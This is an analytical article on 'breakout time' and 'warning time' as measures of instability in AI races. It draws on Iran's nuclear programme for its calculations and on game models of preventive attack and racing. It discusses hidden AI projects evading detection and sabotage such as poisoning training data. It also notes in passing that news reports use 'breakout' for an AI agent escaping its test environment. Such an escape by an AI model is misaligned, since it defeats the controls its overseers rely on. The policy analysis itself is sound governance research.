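# Warning time and breakout time as measures of instability in AI development races

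## What the two measures are and what instability means

Breakout time measures how fast a competitor in artificial intelligence (AI) could overturn its standing against its rivals, and warning time measures how long those rivals would have to react. The term "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control, where analysts used it especially for Iran. Writers on AI policy adopted it because they expect a similar problem. A company or government might build, possibly in secret, a system that gives it a lasting military or economic advantage.

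Suppose a government has promised to hold its AI development at an agreed level, but in January it sets a team to work beyond that level at an undeclared site. A foreign intelligence service may find out by May, from the site's electricity use or from someone who talks. A company abroad may find out only when a product comes out. Both need to know how many months remain before the system is ready and whether they can do anything useful in that time.

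### The measures

A *dash* is an attempt, open or secret, to reach a decisive AI capability as fast as possible. *Breakout time* (B) runs from the start of the dash to the capability that changes the strategic position. *Detection delay* (D) runs from the start of the dash until a rival, or an overseer such as an inspectorate, knows of it. *Warning time* (W) is the remainder:

W = B − D

Knowing about a dash does not stop it. *Response time* (R) is the time a rival or overseer needs to decide on an effective countermeasure and carry it out, and the *margin* is whatever time is left over after that:

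margin = W − R = B − D − R

A negative margin means the warning comes too late, however accurate it is. The *response window*, B − R, is the longest detection delay that still leaves time to act.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of a pause between two AI powers, applies the same test. A country that has stopped development keeps its lead over a cheating rival only if detection and response together take less time than the rival needs to catch up. Response includes more than the countermeasure. Gan cites an American assessment of how to verify START, the nuclear arms reduction treaty, which separated collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered strategically, and having a countermeasure ready in time. The weeks officials spend arguing over an ambiguous satellite picture can be counted in either D or R, but the estimate has to include them.

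Suppose a dash takes 12 months, the rival detects it after 4, and the rival needs 3 months to respond. Warning time is 8 months, the margin is 5, and the response window is 9. If the dash takes 6 months instead and nothing else changes, warning time falls to 2 months and the margin to −1, so the countermeasure arrives a month late. Halving breakout time cuts warning time by three quarters because detection still takes 4 months, which is now most of the dash. To bring the margin back to zero, the rival would have to detect the dash within 3 months. To restore the 5-month margin, it would have to detect and respond within a single month.

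An error in B also leads directly to an error in the margin. *AI breakout time*, a proposal for an enforceable pause posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, raises the concern that planners might estimate breakout time at one year when it is actually four months. With the detection delay in the example, those planners would learn of the dash just as it succeeded.

Writers use "breakout time" for different quantities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it as "the time needed to secretly advance beyond permitted levels of AI capabilities", which is B for a dash that breaks an agreement. Some other writers use the term for the time from detection to deployment, which is W. If detection takes 4 months, a "breakout time of six months" leaves 2 months of warning under the first definition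 and 6 under the second. News reports also use "breakout" for something different, an AI agent getting out of its test environment.

Two other numbers are easy to confuse with breakout time. The *lag* is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. *Catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to reach a leader that had stopped. In Gan's illustrative scenario, which borrows its figures from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a follower with a lag of 6 months needs 12 months to catch up. Much of the follower's progress comes from learning what the leader has already worked out, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes. Catch-up time equals breakout time only if catching the leader is itself the decisive event.

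### Where the clock stops

An estimate of breakout time needs a stated end point. For Iran, the end point was usually having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, which is the definition the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* uses. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* points out that this definition doesn't include building the bomb, and Thielmann used a fuller measure, "effective breakout," alongside the narrow one.

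Several milestones in an AI project could count as the end of the dash. The first is the end of training, when a model exists. The developer can then use the model internally, release it to the public, or give it to armed forces, which must fit it into their own systems. The table uses the 12-month dash from above, with public release in month 12 and invented dates for the other milestones. Detection still takes 4 months and the response takes 3.

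| End point | Breakout time (months) | Warning time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Internal use | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Public deployment | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Military use | 18 | 14 | 11 |

The same project, detected on the same day, leaves a margin of 1 month or of 11.

The right endpoint for measuring time depends on what would cause the damage. A general who fears a new weapon can measure the time until its military use. There is a good case for a much earlier endpoint, because models that never leave the company can still change the race. *AI breakout time* argues that each new frontier model, even one used only internally, speeds up work on its successor. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a game between two AI companies. In the version with hidden progress, a company's internal advances bring neither profit nor risk until deployment.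 This simplification keeps the mathematics tractable but leaves out the speedup from internal models, which is the main concern in *AI breakout time*.

Naming a stage does not specify how capable the system has to be. *AI breakout time* sets the endpoint at "gravely dangerous" capabilities and gives two examples: an AI that can improve itself without human help, and one that can help people carry out attacks with biological weapons. These capabilities could arrive years apart. Barnett and Scher ask for separate breakout times for making AI chips in secret, building a covert data centre and reaching a given level of capability. The first two are intermediate steps, so a short time for either is weak evidence of how long the whole breakout would take.

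Gan acknowledges that decisiveness is an assumption. In the model, a follower breaks out when it overtakes a leader that has paused. Yet in one run, the follower advances in secret during a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader, but the leader then restarts, moves faster, and reaches the most advanced AI in the model first. The follower's lead would not count as a breakout if the term required finishing first.

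### Where the clock starts

Under an agreement, a dash starts on the day a party exceeds the permitted level. Most AI development happens under no such agreement. It is legal and continuous, so no particular day separates ordinary work from a dash. The game in Fudenberg and Koh illustrates the difficulty. Each company chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing at full speed). A company that jumps from a slow pace to full speed starts a dash on a definite date, but one already at full speed cannot accelerate, so an observer watching for acceleration would see nothing.

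An analyst can instead start the clock today and ask how long a dash would take from the present position, but that position changes. *AI breakout time* contrasts AI with uranium. Having 25 pounds of enriched uranium doesn't speed up enriching the next 25, whereas progress in AI speeds up further progress, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous capability takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. On that view, a developer can keep shortening its breakout time through lawful work, without ever making a dash.

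Physical preparation raises the same question. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a state outside an agreement that has obtained enough chips for the largest permitted training run and is starting to build the facilities to house them. The fastest that a frontier data centre has been built so far is around 4 months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows 12 months. This time is counted only if the clock starts when building begins, rather than when the training run begins. Finke estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by about 7 months, so the choice of starting date can change the measured time by as much as the whole lead.

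Warning time is less sensitive to this choice than breakout time. Moving the start back by 4 months adds 4 months to both B and D, so the difference between them stays the same. However, someone who measures breakout from the first day of construction but detection from the first day of training will overestimate warning time by 4 months.

### What makes a dash faster or harder to see

*Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to produce a model. It depends on how many specialised chips a developer has and how long it runs them. Analysts often measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same capacity. More chips make a dash shorter but also more visible, and Barnett and Scher consider compute convenient to monitor because of that visibility.

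*Algorithmic progress* means better methods, which let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. It can both shorten B and lengthen D, because a *hidden project* would need fewer chips. A hidden project is one that its owner conceals from an overseer or from the other parties to an agreement. Barnett and Scher give the example of a dangerous capability that takes only a little further training of an existing model, in which case other nations might get almost no early warning.

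The *automation of AI research* is the use of AI systems to help build better ones. Barnett and Scher think that once AI systems can do this research largely by themselves, breakout times may be very short even for an actor with limited compute. An "intelligence explosion" is the extreme case, in which each generation of systems builds the next faster than the last.

How much this matters for warning depends on whether progress stays smooth. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that if AI became vastly superhuman over months to years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. The paper also says that a large algorithmic breakthrough could catch China unawares, but that such a jump would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

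### Two kinds of instability

Instability concerns what the parties stand to gain by acting on a small margin of time, rather than the margin itself. *Crisis instability* means that each side gains by striking or sabotaging first. *Race instability* means that each side gains by speeding up or by breaking an agreed limit. A race can go on for years with no one tempted to attack, and a state with no hope of winning may still have a reason to sabotage the race.

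Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a crisis could begin if the United States or China came to fear subjugation because it believed the other was on the verge of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Great powers with that fear have sometimes launched preventive wars. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's ostensibly harmless activity, and that an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. It also argues, however, that states might risk nuclear war rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage, especially if there were clear evidence of an intelligence explosion on the other side. On this account, the risk of war depends on how clear the evidence is as well as when it appears.

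An AI race can be unstable even if no one fears an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across the board, will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies race for ordinary profit, and both face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern from which neither company would gain by departing alone. At intermediate risk, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. Hiding internal progress until deployment makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that breaks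 it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

Better information does not always make a race more stable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the phrase "breakout instability" for a case in which a lagging developer learns that its rival is close to a deployable AGI and releases its own unsafe system early, in self-defence. Detection is perfect in this case, so warning time is as long as it can be, but the developer still releases early because the winner takes nearly everything. The newsletter Import AI (2026) summarises another model of racing companies, in which faster news makes stopping first more attractive, since a rational rival will soon follow, but also makes it more attractive to keep racing until the rival has visibly stopped.

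Each kind of instability can increase the other. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both would gain from cooperation. In this model, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, and adding the option of a pre-emptive strike worsens both the competition and the instability.

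### Companies and governments

Companies see little of each other's unreleased work. If a company learns of a rival's system only at release, the detection delay in the table is 12 months. Warning time is then zero if measured to public deployment and −3 months if measured to internal use. The company also has few lawful ways to respond. It can speed up, release something sooner, or abandon a mutual slowdown.

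Governments have intelligence services and satellites, can agree on inspections, and can require companies on their own territory to report. They also have options that companies lack, among which Barnett and Scher list poisoning training data, interfering with a data centre's power supply or with chip manufacturing, and physical attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built a theory of deterrence on such options, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which a state that bids for dominance in AI can expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* identifies the weak point, which is that rivals must detect the bid early enough to sabotage it. Barnett and Scher add that security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and other non-state thieves, yet weak enough for rival states to look in.

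Slow responses may use up some of the time governments gain from earlier detection. Barnett and Scher doubt that governments would have the means of sabotage ready in time, and deciding to bomb a data centre would probably take longer than deciding to bring forward a product launch. A company and its government can therefore face the same foreign dash with different values of D and R, so one's margin is a poor guide to the other's.

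## Iran's nuclear programme: how breakout time was calculated and used

Iran's nuclear programme provides the only long record of governments basing policy on a breakout estimate. When American officials began negotiating over Iran's uranium enrichment, they estimated its breakout time at weeks. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), their instructions were to lengthen it to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. They secured a one-year breakout time in July 2015 through the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, an agreement between Iran and six world powers. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran's breakout time fell to days, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran. Iran's breakout time had been very short for more than two years before the bombing, which weakens the case that a short breakout time leads to war.

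### What the estimate counted

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb depends on. Centrifuges raise that proportion in stages by spinning uranium as a gas, and above about 90% the uranium is weapons-grade. Analysts calculated Iran's breakout time as the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. For that amount, they used the "significant quantity" set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, which is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium.

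Iran would still have to turn the gas into powder and the powder into a metal core, assemble the other components and fit the weapon to a missile. Former American officials have estimated that this work would take about a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to produce the uranium and about two years to build a bomb.

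Analysts ended the breakout calculation at the significant quantity because it was the last milestone that outsiders could expect to see coming. Enrichment on this scale took place in plants that inspectors visited, whereas the later work is easier to hide and its progress is harder to quantify. In the AI example above, the equivalent choice would be to end the calculation at the trained model, ten months before military use.

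### How the 2015 limits gave about a year

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which take account of both how much uranium a plant processes and how far it enriches it. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, set out the main inputs in his Washington Institute fact sheet of March 2015. Producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU, and Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, had been delivering between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. The agreement let Iran keep 6,104 IR-1s installed and use 5,060 of them for enrichment, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* records. At the higher output:

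5,000 SWU ÷ (5,060 centrifuges × 1 SWU a year) = 0.99 years, or about 12 months

At 0.75 SWU the same machines would need 16 months.

Iran could also keep 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%. Using this gas instead of natural uranium would shorten breakout time because it is already partly enriched. Heinonen estimated that breakout with 6,500 centrifuges would take nine months using natural uranium, and seven to eight months if Iran also held 500 kg of low-enriched gas. Based on his estimate, the permitted 300 kg would shorten breakout with 5,060 centrifuges by roughly one to two months, and somewhat more if the centrifuges ran slowly.

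| Output per centrifuge | Natural uranium only | With the permitted stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SWU a year | 12 months | 10–11 months |
| 0.75 SWU a year | 16 months | 13–15 months |

These figures do not account for the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges for higher enrichment or for the machines that would break during the process. The Obama administration's "about 12 months" is well within the range, but a critic could calculate ten months and a supporter fifteen without either making a mistake.

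Negotiators could trade the limits against each other. Defense One explains that a larger stockpile can leave breakout time unchanged if the number of centrifuges falls. The level of enrichment matters most, because most of the work comes in the early stages. The Arms Control Association estimates that enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Heinonen put the share at 85% in The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-IAEA official to 'Post': Iran cutting nuclear breakout time by two months*. If Iran already had enough 20% uranium for one bomb, only 500 to 750 SWU would remain, and the 5,060 centrifuges that needed a year starting from natural uranium could finish in five to eight weeks.

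### From a year to less than a week

The Arms Control Association and the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* both estimate that breakout time was two to three months before the agreements. American negotiators started from an estimate of "weeks", which is consistent with Heinonen's figure for breakout using every centrifuge Iran had installed.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Breakout time |
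|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Heinonen, with the 9,000 centrifuges then running | 3 months |
| March 2015 | Heinonen, with all 18,000 installed IR-1s | 4–6 weeks |
| 2015 | Obama administration, under the agreement | about 12 months |
| January 2019 | Dan Coats, US director of national intelligence | about 12 months |
| June 2020 | Assessment for Israel's defence minister (leaked) | 6 months |
| August 2020 | Arms Control Association, from June inspection data | 3–6 months |
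| February 2023 | Colin Kahl, US under secretary of defense | about 12 days |
| May 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency | probably less than a week |

Iran kept to the limits for a year after the American withdrawal and began exceeding them in May 2019. By June 2020 it held 1,088 kg of low-enriched uranium and was running several hundred advanced centrifuges as well as its IR-1s. Analysts had more than a decade of inspection data on the IR-1 but little on the newer machines, which is one reason the August 2020 range is so wide. Breakout time fell much more steeply after April 2021, when Iran started enriching to 60%.

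Iran told the IAEA about each of its early breaches in advance, and Iranian officials promised to reverse them in exchange for sanctions relief. At that stage, Iran did not behave like a country rushing to build a bomb, and the Arms Control Association interpreted the breaches as bargaining. A government that wants concessions can shorten its breakout time deliberately and publicly, so a falling breakout time may reflect a negotiating tactic or a plan to build a bomb.

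### Detection, judgement and response

The IAEA had to turn the same kind of estimate into a timetable for inspectors. It starts from *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn nuclear material that it has diverted from civilian use into finished metal parts for a bomb. The shorter the conversion time, the more often inspectors need to check the material. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary lists both the times and the resulting goals for detection:

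| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are for the worst case, in which the state has already built the necessary facilities, practised the process and finished the bomb's other parts. The goals can be looser for a state where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity. The IAEA's 2022 glossary keeps the same conversion times but defines detection time more broadly, as the time available to detect any step on a state's path to a bomb.

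For a state that already holds the material, conversion time works as a breakout time, so inspectors could meet a detection goal equal to it and still give no warning. For highly enriched uranium metal, the permitted detection delay is about three weeks longer than the conversion time. Thomas Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, found this gap puzzling. He accepted the conversion estimate of 7 to 10 days, since by his reckoning Los Alamos made the last uranium components for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He argued that even a month was too short for diplomacy to stop a state, or for IAEA staff to report to their board and the board to the Security Council. He added that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

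Detection is also uncertain. The 2001 glossary sets the probability that checks on nuclear accounts will catch a diversion at 90% for its "high" level of assurance and 20% for its "low" one. A one-month detection delay therefore applies only if the check catches the diversion.

American officials had met the problem of slow responses earlier, in arms control with the Soviet Union. The Congressional Research Service (1982) distinguished monitoring, the collection of data, from verification, in which officials assess the data, decide how much a finding matters and choose a response. In 1989 Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment to study how the United States could verify START, a treaty then being negotiated to cut long-range nuclear weapons. The resulting report, *Verification Technologies* (1990), also separated judging whether the Soviets complied from deciding how to respond.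 It reported broad agreement that verification should at least detect militarily significant violations in time for corrective action, but less agreement on what counted as militarily significant. The test survived the Cold War, and the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes American practice in almost the same terms.

The START study also considered shortening the response time by preparing in advance. The United States could continue research on weapons to counter a Soviet breakout, or maintain factories capable of building beyond the treaty's limits. It could also make cheating less rewarding, for instance by deploying mobile missiles that would survive a surprise attack. A government that has already partly built a countermeasure can tolerate a longer delay in detection.

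Heinonen estimated how long it would take to detect an Iranian breach and how much time would remain to respond. If Iran broke the agreement openly, he expected the IAEA to notice within about two weeks at worst and its board to need another week or two for formal action. Detecting a concealed breach would take longer, because environmental samples take at least two months to analyse, and a second set, with Iran's explanations, would take at least another month. That would leave at most nine months of a one-year breakout time. Heinonen thought the terms then under discussion would give a breakout time of only seven or eight months, and he expected the international community to have three or four months to act, which he called extremely short. Iran could also prolong the process by disputing what counted as a breach.

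### Did force follow the shortest times?

Israel's attack on 13 June 2025 did follow a very short breakout estimate, as the Defense Intelligence Agency had put the time at less than a week in May. But Kahl had already told Congress in February 2023 that it was "about 12 days". The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* took a breakout time of about four weeks as the point at which Iran would effectively have a nuclear weapons capability. Iran spent more than two years below that threshold without rushing to build a bomb, and without anyone bombing its enrichment plants.

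On paper, warning time had also run out. Subtracting a 14-day detection delay, Heinonen's worst case for an open violation, from a 12-day breakout time gives a warning time of −2 days, even before allowing any time to respond. If a negative warning time were enough to trigger an attack, one should have come in 2023 or earlier.

Several other things had changed by June 2025. On 31 May the IAEA reported a record stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. A larger stock barely shortens the time to a first bomb, but it increases the number of bombs that could follow. Inspectors also knew less because Iran had ended the agreement's additional inspections in 2021. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel and Iran had twice exchanged direct strikes in 2024, and President Trump's 60-day deadline for Iran to reach a new agreement had just passed. Any of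 these fits the date of the attack better than the fall in breakout time from about 12 days to about 7.

Iran's intentions were also in dispute. Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel justified its attack partly by claiming evidence of progress on weapon components, work that breakout time excludes. If Israel meant what it claimed, it acted partly on a danger that breakout time did not measure, though the figure had been widely quoted for a decade.

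The second war is even harder to explain by breakout time. The United States and Israel launched large-scale strikes on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The strikes followed large protests in Iran, an American military build-up and another round of talks. Breakout would probably have taken longer than in June 2025, because the previous summer's bombing had damaged the enrichment plants. Nobody outside Iran could calculate the time with much confidence, because inspectors could no longer check the stockpile. The two sides announced a ceasefire in April 2026 and signed a memorandum to end the war in June. The ceasefire broke down on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz in a dispute over control of the strait, not enrichment.

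A decade earlier, in 2013, when breakout time was estimated at two to three months, Iran and the six powers instead negotiated an interim agreement. Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20% and diluted or converted what it had already enriched to that level. A breakout time that short or shorter can therefore precede a negotiation, years of inaction or a war. The effect of breakout time can't be separated from other causes using one country's history, but the Iranian case does show that a short breakout time isn't sufficient to bring on an attack.

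Attacks can also shorten breakout time. In April 2021 an explosion that Iran blamed on Israel damaged its main enrichment plant at Natanz, and within days Iran began enriching to 60%. The Arms Control Association had warned eight months earlier that military action would only delay the programme and might push Iran towards building a bomb. It also worried that governments would treat the significant quantity as a deadline and use it to justify a strike.

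### The quarrel over the measure

Critics attacked breakout time from opposite sides, and some thought it made Iran look more dangerous than it was. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) dismissed one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium as not "much of an achievement". A government with a single untested device invites attack and has nothing left to retaliate with, so it would probably want several. Producing two significant quantities from natural uranium takes about twice as long as producing one. The year or more needed to build a weapon makes the danger even less immediate.

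Others thought the official one-year estimate was too generous. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, objected that Iran would keep roughly 14,000 spare centrifuges in storage and would be unlikely to leave them there during a dash for a bomb. He also argued that a bomb might need less uranium than the IAEA's significant quantity. Cochran went further, citing an earlier proposal to cut that quantity to about an eighth. Because separative work is proportional to the amount of uranium, this would shorten twelve months to about six weeks.

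Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, written shortly before the final agreement, gives the fullest defence. It concedes that the one-bomb measure oversimplifies, but argues that Iran would want to be certain its first bomb worked and so would be unlikely to skimp on uranium. As for the spare machines, Iran had installed about 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 in the year after. It had never installed 13,000 even in two years, and inspectors would be very unlikely to miss an attempt to do so.

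That answer is good but incomplete. If Iran had added centrifuges at its best annual pace, 6,000 a year, and each had worked from the day it was installed, Iran would have reached 5,000 SWU in a little over eight months instead of twelve. The defence therefore depends mostly on inspectors noticing early, because slow installation preserves only part of the year.

Secret sites were the most serious gap. Cochran, drawing on work by Marvin Miller, writes that a centrifuge plant able to enrich one bomb's worth of uranium a year would occupy about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts of power. Heinonen called a "sneak-out" through such a plant the hardest violation to detect, and pointed out that the Soviet centrifuge programme had gone undetected for years despite a tremendous intelligence effort. Iran could also enrich uranium part of the way at a declared plant and finish at a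 small hidden one.

The defenders could answer that a dash confined to secret sites would take much longer, because the official estimate assumed that Iran used everything it had. But the extra time helps only if someone finds the site before the dash is finished. The Brookings author agreed that a covert programme was the main danger. He therefore opposed destroying the stored centrifuges, because Iran would then have demanded a factory to make replacements, and a legal factory would have given cover to an illegal one. He has the stronger argument on this point, because it was reasonable to accept a somewhat shorter breakout time at known sites in exchange for a shorter detection delay at unknown ones.

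The estimate was useful for comparing one proposed set of limits with another, since the same assumptions applied to both. It was much less useful for predicting when Iran would have a weapon or when its enemies would attack.

### Uranium and AI inputs

The Iranian calculation divides a known amount of work by the speed at which known machines can do it. An AI version would divide the training compute needed for a decisive capability by the capacity of a developer's chips. Inspectors could in principle estimate that capacity by counting chips, much as they counted centrifuges. But while physicists agree on how much work it takes to enrich uranium to 90%, no one has established how much compute would yield an AI able to overturn the strategic balance, or shown that any fixed amount would.

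An error in the assumed requirement changes the estimated time proportionally. If an analyst estimates 12 months, the dash would take about five weeks if the true requirement is a tenth of the assumed one, and ten years if it is ten times larger. The proposal to cut the significant quantity by a factor of eight would have been almost as disruptive, but in that case both sides agreed on which material to weigh and could calculate the effect of the change.

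Algorithmic progress makes matters worse. The figure of 5,000 SWU will be as accurate in 2035 as it was in 2015, but the equivalent figure for AI keeps falling. A limit on chips that gave a year of breakout time when two governments signed an agreement could give much less two years later, even if nobody had added a chip. Heinonen saw a milder form of the problem in Iran's research on centrifuges that might be ten to twenty times as efficient as the IR-1, though he thought Iran would need at least three years to run them on a semi-industrial scale. By contrast, a better training method is software, so a developer may be able to apply it to the chips it already has.

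Trained models are also harder to account for than uranium. Inspectors can weigh and seal a uranium stockpile, and once Iran has diluted the material or shipped it abroad, that material is no longer available for a dash for a bomb. A developer can secretly copy a model, then hand over or delete the original and still have the copy.

The separation of detection, judgement and response does not depend on this physics, so it applies to AI unchanged. The IAEA's practice of checking most often the material that is closest to a bomb also applies. A model that needs only a little more training to become dangerous resembles highly enriched uranium metal, and uninstalled chips resemble natural uranium. To set inspection intervals, though, an AI inspectorate would need its own table of how long each kind of model or stock of chips would take to become a dangerous system. The IAEA could check the shortest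 time in its table against how long the conversion took at Los Alamos in 1945.

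## Why too little warning could lead rivals to race or attack

Iran's enemies held off attacking for more than two years after its breakout time had fallen below two weeks, so for most of that time they must have preferred to wait. Theorists of war have explained how that preference can reverse when a rising power cannot make a believable promise to its rivals.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so a theory of war has to explain why they fail to settle. Formal theories usually give three reasons: the sides have private information, they cannot divide what they are fighting over, or they cannot rely on each other's promises. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argued that the second reason is a form of the third. Private information leads to bluffing, and a government facing a possible bluff has to gamble, because conceding more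 makes peace more likely but leaves it with less.

A commitment problem can arise even when nobody bluffs. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its power later, and its declining rival would like to accept. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The declining state may therefore fight while it still can.

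The same reasoning applies to a crisis in which whoever strikes first gains an advantage. A state that holds back lets its opponent take that advantage. According to Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), Powell showed that this amounts to a large and rapid shift in power, so crisis instability is also a commitment problem.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Two states have a stake of 100 between them, and an even split gives each of them 50. If one attacks now, it can expect 40, because it wrecks the rival's AI project but pays for the fighting. If the rival breaks out and nobody stops it, the other state keeps only 15. Let *p* be the chance of such an unanswered breakout. Waiting is then worth

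50(1 − *p*) + 15*p* = 50 − 35*p*

Attacking pays when this falls below 40, which happens once *p* exceeds 10/35, or about 29%.

If the rival also expects 40 from a war, both sides would be better off agreeing to keep sharing evenly, with 50 each. But if the rival breaks out, it can take 85, and nothing would force it to keep the agreement. The rival could pay compensation in advance, but only out of what it has today, and the recipient would need to be able to keep the payment after the balance of power changed.

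### How warning time changes the choice

Warning time enters through *p*. A breakout goes unanswered if the rival makes a dash and the detection delay is longer than the response window:

*p* = (chance of a dash) × (chance that D is longer than B − R)

Suppose a government puts the chance of a dash at one half and needs 3 months to respond. It thinks detection could take anywhere from 0 to 12 months, with every delay equally likely.

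| Breakout time (months) | Response window (months) | Chance of detecting too late | *p* | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 25% | 12.5% | 45.6 |
| 9 | 6 | 50% | 25% | 41.3 |
| 8 | 5 | 58% | 29% | 39.8 |
| 6 | 3 | 75% | 37.5% | 36.9 |

Attacking is worth 40, so the government switches to attacking when breakout time drops to about 8 months, even if nothing else about the rival changes. Preparing a countermeasure in advance would reverse that decision, since cutting the response time from 3 months to 1 lowers *p* at a breakout time of 8 months to 21%.

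The chance of a dash matters just as much. If the government estimates it at one in four, *p* cannot exceed 25%, and attacking is not worthwhile even with no warning. This may help explain why nobody bombed Iran's enrichment plants for years.

A frightened state can also race instead of attacking. Suppose racing lowers each side's payoff by 8, mostly by raising the risk of accidents. If the two sides are evenly matched, racing is worth half of 85 plus half of 15, minus 8, or 42. That is better than attacking, and better than waiting once *p* exceeds 8/35, or about 23%. Evenly matched states would therefore start racing at a lower level of fear than would make them attack. A state with only a 30% chance of winning can expect 28 from racing, so if it is frightened enough to act, it does better to attack. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion without numbers in *The Manhattan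 Trap*. They argue that China might leave an American superintelligence project alone if it thought it had a good enough chance of winning, but that this would require a dangerously close race.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues write in *AI and International Security* (OpenAI, 2026) that a nation's belief that it has time to respond can be stabilising because it makes pre-emptive action less likely. They imagine a leading nation and one that is permanently behind. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the weaker nation loses by attacking and can tolerate not attacking. If AI quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage, the weaker nation has much more reason to strike. In this example, an abrupt jump would both shorten the warning and leave less for the loser.

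### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models teams that race to build a powerful AI and can gain speed by neglecting safety. In the model, the risk of disaster rises as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, so it isn't always safer for rivals to know more. The intuition is that a team that doesn't know its rival's position has to choose one level of caution for every position it might be in. If it learns that it is level with its rival, it can see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead, and the rival can see the same.

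In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object that this model leaves out the incentives behind the decision to invest in a race. They also cite Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) as showing that changing who knows what can promote cooperation.

In the RAND game, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to reach AGI first. If either has accelerated, both pay a shared cost, *c*, for the added danger. A country at the baseline pace has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates. Accelerating alone pays when

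(0.5 − *x*) × (winner's payoff − loser's payoff) > *c*

With the earlier payoffs of 85 and 15, and *x* set to 0.3, the left side is 14. The table shows one country's expected payoff for a shared cost below 14 and for one above it.

| Choices | Shared cost of 8 | Shared cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 50 | 50 |
| Only this country accelerates | 56 | 44 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 28 | 16 |
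| Both accelerate | 42 | 30 |

When the cost is 8, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries accelerate and get 42 each instead of 50. When the cost is 20, neither wants to accelerate first, so mutual restraint is stable. A race is also stable, because once one country accelerates, both bear the cost anyway, and the other would only make its own defeat more likely by holding back.

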